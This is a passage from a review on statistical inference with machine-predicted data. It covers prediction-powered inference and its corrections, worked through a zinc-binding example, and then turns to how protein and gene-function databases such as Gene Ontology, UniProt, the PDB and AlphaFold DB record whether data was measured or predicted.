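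These precautions don't help if a predictor influenced the test label. The *Critical assessment* study excluded variants that already had a classification in the main databases, but it acknowledges that laboratories may have used some of the tested tools to classify the newer ones. Laboratory measurements avoid this problem, although they may test a protein function that has little to do with the disease.

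Developers can also check whether a model depends on a suspect input. *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of one gene linked to a blood-vessel disorder, compared a model that used the predictor REVEL and population frequency with one that used neither. On the 117 best-supported labels, the first model ranked a pathogenic variant above a benign one 99.5% of the time, and the second 93.0% of the time. The gap could come from circularity or useful information in the two inputs. Only nine of the variants were benign, so the estimates are very uncertain.

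Karchin and colleagues want developers to tell users whether a particular variant was in the training data and which kinds of evidence went into its score. Laboratories could then give less weight to a prediction that repeats evidence they already have. The researchers also call for repeated blind tests by independent groups.

The most direct solution is to remove the predictor's contribution from the label. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* did this with expert classifications from ClinGen, a US programme that evaluates genes and variants. It recalculated each classification without the predictive and experimental evidence, then compared the result with a classification based only on those two kinds of evidence. This works only if the database lists the evidence behind each classification, which ClinVar does not always do.

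## Can predictions stand in for measurements in a statistical analysis?

Many researchers use predictions to estimate something about a population, such as how much of a forest has disappeared or whether a disease is more common in one group than another. They have typically measured the outcome, Y, in a few cases and predicted it in many more. The cases with both a trusted measurement and a prediction form a gold-standard sample.

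The researchers could ignore the predictions and analyse only the measured cases. This is valid if those cases are a random sample, but there may be too few of them to give a useful answer. The researchers could instead treat every prediction as a measurement. Salerno and colleagues call this the naive analysis, and it gives a precise estimate, but usually of the wrong quantity.

### What the naive analysis estimates

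Suppose 20% of the proteins in a large collection bind zinc, and a classifier correctly classifies 90% of those that do and 90% of those that don't. Among 10,000 proteins, it correctly labels 1,800 of the 2,000 zinc binders, but it also labels 800 of the other 8,000 as binders. Treating these predictions as measurements gives an estimate of 2,600 out of 10,000, or 26%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 25.1% to 26.9%, which excludes the true rate. A million predictions would narrow the interval to between 25.9% and 26.1%, making the wrong estimate look more certain.

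The size of the error depends on the true rate. If half the proteins bound zinc, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out and the naive estimate would be right. If only 5% did, the same classifier would give an estimate of 14%.

Salerno and colleagues split the error into two parts. Let θ be the true quantity, η the value that the same analysis would give if predictions replaced the measurements across the whole population, and η̂ the estimate from the data at hand. Then

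E[η̂] − θ = (E[η̂] − η) + (η − θ)

where E[η̂] is the average estimate over many repetitions of the study. The difference E[η̂] − η is the "estimation bias". It can arise, for example, when researchers use the same data to find a promising subgroup and to test it. It tends to shrink as the training data grow and become more representative. The difference η − θ is the "estimator bias", which remains even with an infinite number of predictions. In the zinc example, the estimation bias is zero and the estimator bias is six percentage points.

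The error bars are also too narrow, because predictions usually vary less than the real values. A model that estimates income from satellite images gives the same figure to every household whose surroundings look the same, even though their incomes differ. The naive analysis leaves out this variation and the uncertainty in the model itself, which would have made somewhat different predictions with a different training sample.

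### Why high accuracy is not enough

A simulation by Salerno and colleagues shows how little a predictor's accuracy can matter when its predictions replace measurements. They made Y the sum of ten independent factors plus noise, each with the same variance. They wanted to estimate how much Y rises when the first factor rises by one unit, a slope whose true value is 1. They trained four predictors on different sets of factors, then used each one's predictions in place of Y.

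| Factors the predictor uses | Share of the variation in Y it could explain | Slope from its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 91% | Near 1 |
| First and second | 18% | Near 1 |
| Second to tenth | 82% | Near 0 |
| Second and third | 18% | Near 0 |

The shares follow from the set-up if each predictor makes perfect use of its factors. The predictor that uses the second to tenth factors is very accurate, but its predictions contain no information about the first factor, so the naive analysis shows no effect of that factor. The predictor that uses only the first two factors is far less accurate, but the slope estimated from its predictions is about right. The error bars on that slope are only about a third as wide as they should be, because the predictions leave out most of the variation in Y.

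Prediction errors are especially harmful when they are related to the variable under study. Suppose a researcher compares zinc binding in bacteria and fungi, and the true rate is 20% in both. If the classifier is 90% accurate for bacterial proteins and 98% accurate for fungal ones, the predicted rates would be 26% and 21.2%. With thousands of proteins in each group, this difference would look highly significant, although it comes entirely from the classifier. Even equal accuracy can distort the comparison. If the true rates were 20% and 40% and the classifier were 90% accurate in both groups, the predicted rates would be 26% and 42%, which shrinks the difference from 20 points to 16.

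Salerno and colleagues found errors of this kind in real data on Florida voters, who had reported their own race. When the researchers instead assigned each voter the most likely race for their surname, they underestimated white voters' turnout by about one percentage point. They underestimated turnout in the "other" category by 1.7 points, even though the assignments were right 96% of the time about whether a voter belonged to that category. A classifier can be that accurate for a small group by almost never assigning anyone to it, and this one was barely better than chance at telling members from non-members.

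Even a simple formula can serve as the predictor. Body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height, in effect predicts a person's body fat. Salerno and colleagues compared it with body fat measured by a low-dose X-ray scan in a US health survey. The two were strongly correlated, but defining obesity by BMI instead of the scan changed the size and sometimes the direction of obesity's associations with age, sex and race.

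### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the gold-standard sample to estimate how far the predictions shift the answer, and then removes the shift. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method for averages, percentiles and regression slopes. For an average, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The first sum adds up the predictions f_j for the N cases without measurements. The second adds up the measured value minus the predicted value for the n cases that have both.

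Suppose someone tests 200 more proteins for zinc binding in the laboratory and also runs the classifier on them. On average, the classifier will wrongly label 16 of them as binders and miss 4 real binders. Measurement minus prediction then averages (4 − 16)/200, or −6 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 26% to 20%.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

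and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. For the zinc example, that gives 20% plus or minus 4.4 points. The 200 measurements alone would give plus or minus 5.5 points, and it would take about 320 of them to reach 4.4. The 10,000 predictions are therefore worth roughly 120 extra laboratory tests.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the gold-standard sample. Even an unlimited number of predictions would narrow the margin only from 4.4 points to 4.3. The naive interval is just plus or minus 0.9 points because it ignores the uncertainty about the classifier's errors.

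The method needs no assumption about how good the predictor is. If the classifier were no better than a coin toss, the estimate would still be right on average, but the margin would grow to 8.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the predictions. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that when the measured cases are a small share of the total, the predictions help only if

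Var(f) < 2 Cov(Y, f)

where Cov(Y, f) is the covariance, a measure of how closely the predictions follow the measurements.

A later version of the method avoids most of this risk by giving the predictions a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes it as

θ̂ = (λ/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − λ f_i)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the predictions. The best weight in the zinc example is about 0.65, which narrows the margin to 3.8 points. Software estimates the weight from the data, so the result is guaranteed to be at least as precise as the measurements alone only when the sample is large. Song and colleagues cite a proof that, for normally distributed data, the weighted version helps only if the correlation between predictions and measurements is above 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 with 200 measured cases and 0.35 with ten.

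The idea is much older than machine learning. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their estimate of an average is the "difference estimator" from survey statistics. Salerno and colleagues trace the approach to the 1930s, when statisticians began to combine a cheap measurement of many cases with an expensive measurement of a few. The main change is that the cheaper measurement now often comes from a model whose workings and training data the analyst can't inspect.

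### Two conditions that are easy to break

The measured cases have to represent the rest. Otherwise, the classifier may make different errors on them than on the unmeasured cases, and the correction will be wrong. Random selection makes the measured cases representative, but biologists rarely choose proteins at random. For example, Rembeza and Engqvist tested a mostly bacterial enzyme class in which few of the characterised proteins came from bacteria. Those proteins would be a poor basis for estimating how often the bacterial labels were wrong.

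Song and colleagues tested this condition on 46,418 US housing records with both real and predicted prices. They made expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely as cheaper ones to enter the measured sample, then estimated how prices relate to income, night-time lights and road length. Every version of prediction-powered inference they tried gave biased results. The analysis of the measured houses alone was also biased, so the predictions did not cause the bias. Researchers can check whether the measured and unmeasured cases look alike in other respects, but they can't check whether selection depended on the outcome, because they don't know the outcome for the unmeasured cases.

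The other condition is that the predictor was not trained on the measured cases. A model usually does better on its training data than on new cases, so the differences between measurement and prediction look too small. The correction is then too weak and the interval too narrow.

Training the predictor on the gold-standard sample can make confidence intervals much less reliable. When that sample made up half of the predictor's 2,000 training houses, the 90% confidence intervals for the effect of income contained the true value only 51% of the time. They were about a third as wide as the intervals from the measured houses alone. Keeping the two sets of houses separate restored coverage to about 90%. The overlap did no visible harm when the gold-standard sample made up only 4% of the training data, presumably because the predictor could not fit those houses as closely.

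The condition is hard to meet for AlphaFold, which was trained on the Protein Data Bank. The proteins with the best experimental structures are often in its training data, so a correction based on them could understate its errors on other proteins. Newer structures are safer, though they may not be typical of proteins in general.

Researchers without a ready-made predictor can train one on the measured cases without breaking this condition. *Cross-prediction-powered inference* describes how to use each measured case for both training and correction. The analyst divides the cases into, say, five groups, trains a model on four of them, and uses it to predict the fifth. After five rounds, every measured case has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. In Song and colleagues' tests, though, the resulting intervals were sometimes wider than those from the measured houses alone, and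 they became clearly narrower only when the predictor had a much more informative input.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting the result from the measured cases alongside the corrected result. If the two are similar, the predictions are less likely to have changed what the analysis estimates. They also warn that a narrower interval shows that the predictions added useful information, not that the predictor is accurate.

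### The dispute over the 2020 method

Wang, McCormick and Leek (2020) proposed an earlier correction, called post-prediction inference, in *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning*. It is based on the observation that good predictions often have a simple relationship to the true values, such as a straight line. The analyst estimates this relationship in the gold-standard sample and uses it to adjust the predictions for all the other cases. The analyst then runs the main analysis on the adjusted values, with wider error bars.

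Motwani and Witten (2024), in *Revisiting inference after prediction*, showed that this method generally estimates the wrong quantity. In the simplest version, for a regression slope, it amounts to

corrected slope = naive slope × Cov(Y, f) / Var(f)

The accurate predictor from the earlier example leaves out the first of the ten factors. Its naive slope is 0 although the true slope is 1, and multiplying 0 by any number still gives 0. Prediction-powered inference instead calculates the slope twice in the gold-standard sample, once with the measurements (about 1) and once with the predictions (about 0). It then adds the difference to the naive slope, which gives the correct slope of about 1.

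Motwani and Witten found that the 2020 method is reliable if the predictor's inputs include the variable under study and it gives the exact average outcome for every combination of those inputs. In that case, the naive slope is also right, so there is no bias to correct. Real models rarely meet this standard, and an analyst who can't inspect the model can't confirm that it does.

The flaw was easy to miss in the original simulations. Motwani and Witten also found that the method produced about the right number of false positives with 300 cases each for training, measurement and prediction. At other sample sizes it produced too many, and the excess grew as they added data. A larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value, so it is less likely to include the right one. Prediction-powered inference passed the same tests.

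*A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025), which McCormick and Leek later co-wrote, traces the problem to an assumption that the prediction errors left over after the adjustment are unrelated to the variable under study. In one simulation where this assumption was false, the 2020 method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 15% of the time, and the naive intervals never did. The repaired method uses the gold-standard sample to estimate the relationship between the leftover errors and the variable, and its intervals contained the true value 92% of the time.

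Both sides agree on when the original method fails, so little of the dispute remains. The repaired method isn't an obvious choice either. In that simulation, its intervals were about 40% wider than those from the measured cases alone. Weighted prediction-powered inference gave intervals of almost the same width as the measured cases alone.

### AlphaFold and disordered regions

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on a question that biologists had already studied. Cells often attach small chemical groups to a protein after making it, and the question was whether these modifications are more common in disordered regions. The earlier study used AlphaFold's structures to predict which residues were disordered, then treated these predictions as observations.

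The odds ratio compares the odds that a modified residue is disordered with the odds for an unmodified one. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Angelopoulos and colleagues had 10,803 residues for which they knew both the prediction and the accepted answer. They repeatedly hid most of the answers and tried to recover the odds ratio from the rest. The naive analysis substantially overestimated the ratio and gave an interval that was far too narrow. Prediction-powered inference needed 316 measured residues to establish that the ratio was above 1, while an analysis using only measurements needed 799.

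They ran similar tests in other fields.

| What the test had to establish | Measured cases needed with predictions | Measured cases needed without |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications are more common in disordered regions | 316 | 799 |
| More than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Part of the Amazon forest was lost between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |
| Median activity of a yeast gene is above a set level | 764 | 900 |

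The savings range from 15% to 60%. The naive interval missed the true value in every example, including the Amazon, where the predictions came from satellite images. However, the researchers chose the measured cases at random from data in which every true value was already known, so the sample was representative by design. A biologist who has to use whatever measurements exist may get a less reliable result.

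The correction can also make an individual estimate worse. Salerno and colleagues applied it to the Florida voters, using the reported race of only 20% of them. The error for Black voters rose from 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points, because the naive estimate happened to be very good and the correction added some noise. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.02 for white voters and from 1.71 to 0.58 for the "other" category.

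### Predicted explanatory variables and uneven samples

So far, the predicted value has been the outcome. Often it is one of the explanatory variables instead, as when economists use satellite images to estimate local conditions and then ask how these affect house prices. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, analyse a method that covers both situations. It runs the same analysis three times and combines the results:

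θ̂ = γ̂_rest + (θ̂_measured − γ̂_measured)

Here γ̂_rest comes from the cases that have only predictions. The other two results come from the gold-standard sample, where θ̂_measured uses the measurements and γ̂_measured uses the predictions. To get the error bars, the analyst draws many new samples from the data with replacement, repeats the calculation on each and sees how much the answer varies. This works for many kinds of analysis without a new formula for each.

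Kluger and colleagues tested this on the relationship between house prices and night-time lights, with 40,000 locations per trial. Only 1,500 of these had accurate figures for lights and roads, and the rest had predictions from daytime satellite images. The naive analysis, which treated the predictions as measurements, consistently overestimated the effect of the lights. An estimate from the 1,500 accurate cases alone was right on average, but it varied so much between trials that it was sometimes further off than the naive one. The estimate that combined the accurate figures with the predictions was nearly unbiased and varied less. In some of their other examples, the naive estimate was off by a third or more.

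The method also works when some cases were more likely to be measured than others, as long as the analyst knows the probabilities. Suppose a laboratory tests one in ten proteins from common families and half of those from rare ones. Each difference between measurement and prediction then counts ten times for a common family and twice for a rare one, which corrects for the uneven sampling. Every kind of case must have some chance of being measured, because weighting can't make up for a family that nobody tested. Kluger and colleagues also cover samples in which researchers measure whole clusters, such as every house in a few chosen districts.

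Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use the same kind of weighting for texts that language models have sorted into categories, such as fact and opinion. They ask whether it helps to keep the model's probability for each category instead of only its top choice. In principle it should, because if the zinc classifier gave every protein its true probability of binding zinc (69% for those it labels as binders and about 3% for the others), the average would be exactly 20%.

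Real models' probabilities are less dependable. Wang and Li compared three language models on three sets of texts. Without correction, the probabilities gave smaller errors than the top choices in only five of nine comparisons. After correction with a few hundred human labels, the probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine, and with the simplest correction method, errors were 3% to 21% smaller than with the top choices. Saving the probabilities takes almost no extra effort, so researchers who plan to correct their results have good reason to keep them.

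The same study offers some evidence for the naive analysis. On protest reports, the uncorrected results were closer to the truth overall than the corrected ones for all three models. The correction relied on only 450 human labels, and the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed. In the zinc example, this would happen with fewer than about 27 measured proteins. But a researcher has to measure some cases to know whether the bias is small, and the naive error bars omit the bias whatever its size.

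### Without a gold-standard sample

If nobody has measured any of the cases, researchers have to bring in information about the errors from somewhere else. When they know how often a classifier is right in another population, they can work backwards from the predicted rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which dates from 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

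Here p is the predicted rate, q₁ is the classifier's sensitivity (the share of actual positives it labels correctly), and q₀ is its specificity (the share of actual negatives it labels correctly). For the zinc classifier, this gives (0.26 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 20%.

The accuracy of the corrected estimate depends on how well the borrowed error rates match those in the new population. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 88% of the non-binders there, not the assumed 90%. If the true rate of binders were 20%, the corrected estimate would be 22%. If the true rate were only 2%, the same discrepancy would produce an estimate of about 4.5%, more than double the true rate.

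*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether items from different reviews of the same paper were similar. The researchers measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs of items and used those rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. But in none of the 164 pairs were both reviewers human, so the researchers had to assume that the same error rates applied to such pairs, an assumption the paper calls "plausible but untested".

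Older statistical methods for imperfect measurements also work without a gold-standard sample, but Kluger and colleagues note that these methods depend on assumptions about the errors. A common assumption is that the errors are unrelated to the outcome once the true value is known. The errors of a model trained for a different purpose may not meet this condition, and researchers can't check this from the predictions alone.

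When the assumptions are uncertain, it is more honest to report a range than a single figure. If the zinc classifier's sensitivity and specificity are known only to lie between 85% and 95%, a predicted rate of 26% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 26%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) develops a more elaborate version of this approach for studies that have some measurements but not a representative set. It starts by assuming that, once the true outcome and the other recorded variables are known, the AI's output gives no further information about which outcomes are missing. It then relaxes this assumption step by step and calculates how much the range of possible answers widens, which shows how badly the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed.

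Some kinds of prediction are harder to correct. Salerno and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in a predicted protein structure comes largely from the model's structural assumptions, not from noisy labels, and they regard reliable inference without any labels as an open problem. Researchers who have no labels can still describe the predictions. For example, they can report that a model classified 26% of a set of proteins as zinc binders, whatever its error rate, but they need measurements to claim that 26% of the proteins bind zinc.

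## How is the origin of a data item recorded?

Researchers need to know which values someone measured and which a program predicted so they can correct for prediction errors and keep test sets independent. Provenance is the record of where a data item came from, which can vary in detail. A flag shows only that a program predicted the item. A version label also identifies the program and its version. An input list names the specific data the program used, such as the protein whose function label it copied.

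Pop and colleagues argue that databases need the input list, because someone may later find that one of the inputs was wrong.

### Why the inputs matter

Suppose a laboratory has tested proteins A and B and given them the same label. Version 2.1 of a program then copies that label along these arrows:

```
A (tested) ──→ C ──→ E
               ├───→ F
               └───→ H
                     ↑
B (tested) ──→ D ────┘
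               └───→ G
```

The laboratory later finds that it was wrong about A. What the curators can do next depends on what the database recorded.

| What each record contains | Labels the curators have to recheck |
|---|---|
| A flag | C, D, E, F, G, H |
| A version label | C, D, E, F, G, H |
| An input list | C, E, F, H |

If the database records only flags or version labels, the curators have to recheck or delete every predicted label, including those of D and G, which never depended on A. Input lists let them follow the arrows from A to find the labels that did. In a database with a hundred million predicted labels, curators could trace the effects of one corrected protein this way, but they could never recheck every label.

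Protein H can keep its label because D also supports it. Gene Ontology files can record this. In their format, defined in the Gene Ontology Consortium's *GO Annotation File (GAF) 2.2*, a vertical bar between two inputs means that either is enough, and a comma means that the inference needs both. H's inputs would appear as C|D.

A withdrawn label isn't necessarily false. Protein E may really have the function, but the label needs new evidence.

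Version labels help users identify predictions affected by a fault in the program. RCSB PDB's update of the 999,255 AlphaFold models on its website to version 4 corrected 26,934 that had low accuracy because of a known problem. Anyone with an older download can check its version number to see whether it predates the correction.

### Labels on gene function

Every annotation in the Gene Ontology has an evidence code. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six groups: experiments, evolutionary trees, computational analysis, statements by authors, statements by curators, and automatic annotation. The code IDA, for example, means that a laboratory tested the protein directly. IEA (Inferred from Electronic Annotation) means that a program made the annotation and no curator reviewed it.

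Each annotation is one line in a file with 17 columns. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Understanding the source (and quality) of Inferred from Electronic Annotation (IEA)*, a help-desk discussion, includes two real examples from bacteria. These are their main columns:

| Column | Protein from the gene mpl | Protein from the gene rplA |
|---|---|---|
| UniProt entry | A0A011N8T2 | A0A009KJV3 |
| Term | GO:0071555 (cell wall organisation) | GO:0003723 (RNA binding) |
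| Reference | GO_REF:0000002 | GO_REF:0000043 |
| Evidence code | IEA | IEA |
| With/From | InterPro:IPR005757 | UniProtKB-KW:KW-0694 |
| Date | 12 June 2021 | 12 June 2021 |
| Assigned by | InterPro | UniProt |

The Reference column identifies the method, and the With/From column identifies the input. The mpl protein matched IPR005757, a sequence pattern in the InterPro database, which groups proteins into families. Curators had linked that pattern to the term "cell wall organisation", so every protein that matches the pattern gets that term. The rplA protein already had the UniProt keyword for RNA binding, and a program converted it into the equivalent ontology term.

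Both records therefore have an input list, but it contains only a pattern or a keyword. To find an experiment, a reader still has to work out why the pattern has that term, or why the protein has that keyword. According to the guide, users generally cannot trace IEA annotations to an experimental source.

Enzyme annotations have the same problem. One method, which the Gene Ontology Consortium calls "transitive assignment", converts a protein's EC number into the equivalent ontology term. If the EC number is wrong, as it seems to be for most proteins assigned to EC 1.1.3.15, the new annotation is wrong too, and its record identifies only that number as the source.

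The origin of annotations with the code IBA (Inferred from Biological aspect of Ancestor) is better recorded. Curators examine a protein family's evolutionary tree and mark the branches where a function appeared or disappeared. Members of the family then inherit the function, and readers can trace each annotation to the experiments on related proteins that support it.

The Gene Ontology has also used expiry dates. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *GORULE:0000001 Basic GAF checks* lists a check that removes every IEA annotation more than a year old, so the source database has to generate it again. If the evidence no longer supports the annotation, it should disappear without anyone having to trace it. This doesn't work if the new run starts from another copy of the same mistake.

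One weakness of the GO codes is that IEA describes who or what made an annotation, while most other codes describe the evidence for it. If a curator approves a match between two sequences, the code refers to sequence similarity, but if a program accepts the same match, the code is IEA, which doesn't show the type of evidence. A curator quoted in the GO Wiki's *Electronically curated flag* proposed recording the evidence separately from who or what made the annotation.

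UniProt's evidence tags use the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO), which has two terms for each type of evidence, one for annotations made by a curator and one for annotations made by a program. For example, ECO:0000211 means that a program made the annotation from a match found by BLAST, a sequence-search tool. UniProt attaches the ECO number to a source, which may be a publication, another protein or an annotation rule.

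Nadendla, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *ECO*, count 1,941 ECO terms and report that 98.9% of Swiss-Prot proteins and 99.9% of TrEMBL proteins have at least some annotations with these terms. That is very good coverage, but it does not measure how strong the evidence is. TrEMBL has the higher figure even though its annotations are automatic.

Detail can also disappear when an annotation moves between databases. Groups that use ECO have to convert its terms to the broader GO codes before they submit annotations in GO's standard format. Nadendla and colleagues found that the automatic conversion sometimes chose the wrong GO code, and in September 2021 they replaced it with a table that curators maintain.

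GenBank has separate "experiment" and "inference" fields. An inference such as "ab initio prediction:Genscan:2.0" names a gene-finding program and its version. Other inferences name the sequence record that the submitter used for comparison. But Goudey and colleagues found that many bacterial records lack this information.

### Predicted structures

The PDB keeps predictions out of its archive, though it once accepted theoretical models alongside experimental structures. According to RCSB PDB's *Access to Legacy Theoretical Models*, the PDB moved these models to a separate area on 1 July 2002 and has not accepted new ones since 15 October 2006. The old models can still be downloaded but aren't included in the archive's statistics.

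wwPDB (2006), the international partnership that runs the archive, announced the policy in August 2006 on the recommendation of a working group of structural and computational biologists. The policy limits deposits to coordinates "substantially determined by experimental measurements" on real specimens. The word "substantially" allows structures that began as predictions, so a crystallographer can refine an AlphaFold model against X-ray data and deposit the result.

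Researchers can deposit purely theoretical models in ModelArchive. Proteopedia's *ModelArchive* explains that most of these models accompany a paper. For example, Rennie and Oliver list a set of more than 67,000 predicted virus proteins there. The set has its own DOI, a permanent identifier that later papers can cite.

ModelArchive has guidelines on the minimum and desirable information to supply with each model, and prefers files in the PDB's standard format. ModelCIF extends that format to predictions by adding fields for the target sequence, the software and its version, the modelling steps, any experimental structures used as templates, and the confidence scores. The pLDDT score has its own field, so a program doesn't have to infer what the B-factor column contains.

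The name of an AlphaFold file records some of its provenance. In AF-A6NNY8-F1-v4, an example from Rennie and Oliver, "AF" identifies the structure as an AlphaFold prediction, "A6NNY8" is the UniProt entry for the sequence, "F1" means the first fragment, and "v4" is the database version. The name does not show which version of the UniProt sequence AlphaFold used.

The link to a UniProt entry lets users find structures whose sequences have since changed, as Tsitsa and colleagues did. *AlphaSync is an enhanced AlphaFold structure database synchronized with UniProt* describes a database that updates predictions to match UniProt, and reports updated structures for 39,961 proteins.

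The PDB's US website, RCSB.org, shows predictions alongside experimental structures. A dark blue flask icon marks an experimental structure, and a light blue computer icon marks a predicted one (RCSB PDB, *General Help*). Searches leave out predictions unless the user switches them on (RCSB PDB, *Overview*). This default is sensible because users who don't know the difference get only experimental structures. But the icons appear only on the website, so anyone who downloads a structure has to rely on the information in the file to tell whether it is predicted.

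### What the labels achieve

Evidence codes let researchers choose how much prediction to accept. *ScGOclust*, a tool that compares cell types between distant species, recommends two sets of annotations. The standard set leaves out IEA annotations, and the stringent set also leaves out nearly all those from computational analysis and evolutionary trees. According to LBGI's *What is the source the Gene Ontology annotation?*, its site leaves the choice to readers by showing annotations with every evidence code, with reviewed ones in blue and automatic ones in grey.

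Filtering strictly by type of evidence removes a lot of information. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotations from experiments alone cover 68% of human protein-coding genes, while reviewed annotations from evolutionary trees cover 82%. The loss is greater for RNA molecules that don't encode proteins. Of about 108,000 annotations for these molecules, 13,000 have direct experimental evidence, 5,000 were manually reviewed on other grounds, and 90,000 are computational. Removing the computational ones would leave only a sixth of the annotations.

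An evidence code is also a poor measure of quality. For 144 organisms, annotations from the reviewed family trees have the code IBA. For many other genomes, a program called TreeGrafter places new proteins in the same trees, and its annotations have the code IEA. A filter that removes every IEA annotation therefore removes TreeGrafter's annotations along with much cruder guesses. A user could keep the TreeGrafter annotations by checking the Reference column.

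The user who wrote to the help desk had assumed that the guide listed the three main IEA methods in order of reliability. A member of the ontology's staff replied that this seemed reasonable, but that as far as they knew nobody had tested it. In an older discussion, the GO Wiki's *Annotation consistency*, curators suggested measuring each method's accuracy by checking how many of its links between patterns and terms had experimental support. One of them recalled evidence that some electronic annotations were of high quality. Jones and colleagues' estimate for curators' similarity-based labels suggests that manual review doesn't guarantee reliability either.

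Aleksander and colleagues say that the ontology excludes functions predicted by the AI tools in CAFA, a contest for such programs, because these predictions are not yet precise enough. This protects users who ignore evidence codes, but it also withholds any correct predictions from users who would have treated them with caution.

Many users ignore the codes. Pop and colleagues say that databases usually provide plenty of information about provenance, but many people either don't understand it or disregard it, especially in large computational analyses. This may be because the records are hard to interpret. The user in the help-desk discussion had read the documentation and still couldn't tell which column identified the method. They had assumed that the database named in the With/From column was the source of the annotation, but one group can make an annotation using another group's identifier.

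Labels also depend on the people who submit the data. Pop and colleagues point out that databases cannot readily check whether a submitter has described an item's origin correctly. In March 2025 they knew of no software that could identify computed data after the fact, so a predicted measurement submitted as a real one may be impossible to detect. This risk extends beyond proteins, since hospitals can generate virtual patients to protect privacy, and computer models of cells or organs can produce results that look experimental.

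Honest submitters also leave gaps, because the PDB relies on authors to report when the paper about a structure comes out, and some never do. Vollmar, Westrip and colleagues (2026), in *Associating protein residues in the literature with structural data*, found missing links of this kind while processing crystallography journals. They used 35 papers to add the main publication to 94 PDB entries.

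### Text that AI writes or extracts

InterPro contains protein family summaries written by a language model, particularly for families from a collection called PANTHER. Pop and colleagues praise the site for flagging these summaries prominently. Readers who see the flag know to check a summary before relying on it, but to check it they also need to know which papers or database entries the model drew on. Anyone who copies the text elsewhere has to copy the flag too.

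AlphaFold DB's annotations of individual residues are more complicated. According to the AlphaFold Database, a language-processing model finds residues and mutations mentioned in structural biology papers and links each one to a UniProt sequence. Software then transfers the annotations from experimental structures in the PDB to AlphaFold's predictions. A reader can click on a residue in a predicted structure to go to a paper about it.

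These annotations appear to build on the system that Vollmar and colleagues developed for three crystallography journals. Its model labels words as residues, mutations, species and so on. Training began with ten articles that seven curators had annotated by hand, according to *Dataset from a human-in-the-loop approach to identify functionally important protein residues*.

Vollmar and colleagues store each mention with its exact words, the text on either side, the type of mention and the model's confidence. They also add the PDB entry, the chain and the UniProt residue where they can. In one record, the exact words are "Glu89H", the type is "residue name number" and the confidence is 0.9989. If a later check corrects the type, the record lists "post_processing" as the annotator and "removed" in place of the model's score, so users can see that the model didn't choose that type.

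The version in routine use is a compressed model that runs on ordinary computers. On a separate set of test articles, 92% of the residue mentions it reported were correct, and it found 93% of the actual mentions. It was much worse at mutations, and by the strictest measure only 43% of those it reported were correct.

Later checks remove many of these errors, because the system discards any mention that it can't match to a residue in the structure. In one paper, the model mistook "pET", part of the name of a piece of laboratory DNA, for a mutation, with a confidence of 0.47. The checks can also remove correct results. "Glu89H" was a genuine mention, but the system failed to strip the extra "H", so it never displayed the mention. The system produced 781,892 rows of annotations from 3,153 papers, covering just over 10,000 structures.

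The transfer between structures uses SIFTS, a resource that matches each residue in a PDB structure to its position in the UniProt sequence. *Unified access to up-to-date residue-level annotations from UniProtKB and other biological databases* explains that curators match the protein to its sequence, and software then aligns the residues. This transfer is safer than copying a function from a related protein because both structures represent the same UniProt sequence.

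To judge one of these annotations, a reader needs to check each step that produced it.

| Step | What can go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers describe a residue in a paper | They may be suggesting a role that they haven't tested | The original sentence and the experiment |
| A model finds the mention | It may misread the text | The exact words and the model's confidence |
| Software links the mention to a sequence | The paper may number the residues differently | The PDB entry, chain and residue number |
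| Software transfers it to the prediction | The experiment may have used a mutant, or a partner missing from the prediction | The experimental conditions and the residue's pLDDT |

According to the AlphaFold Database, the transfer ensures that experimental evidence supports the annotations. Each annotation does start from an experimental structure, but the paper may only have proposed what the residue does. An experiment on a residue also doesn't confirm where AlphaFold placed it. A residue with a well-established role in binding zinc can still be in the wrong position in the predicted structure.

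### The cost of fuller records

Listing every input behind an annotation takes very little space when many annotations share a rule. The large extension of UniProt's rules produced about 13,000 predictions per rule. Each prediction needs to record only its rule's identifier, because the evidence can be listed once with the rule.

Recording the origin of a predicted structure takes more storage, because AlphaFold also uses an alignment of related sequences. If each of the 241 million predictions in AlphaFold DB used 5,000 related sequences, and each sequence's identifier took up ten bytes, the lists would fill about 12 terabytes. Recording only the sequence database releases and the search settings would take less space. Anyone who needs a list could then run the search again, as long as someone has kept the old releases.

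For a neural network, a complete input list may not be much use. DeepECtransformer learned from about 17.6 million sequences, and in principle each of them influenced every prediction, so if one training label were wrong, the list would mark every prediction as suspect. Pop and colleagues note that measuring how much a single training example affected a given output is still an open problem. Until such measurement improves, the practical options are to publish the training data for each version and to retrain the model after major corrections. A predictor such as HiFi-NN could at least list the 20 neighbours whose labels it used.

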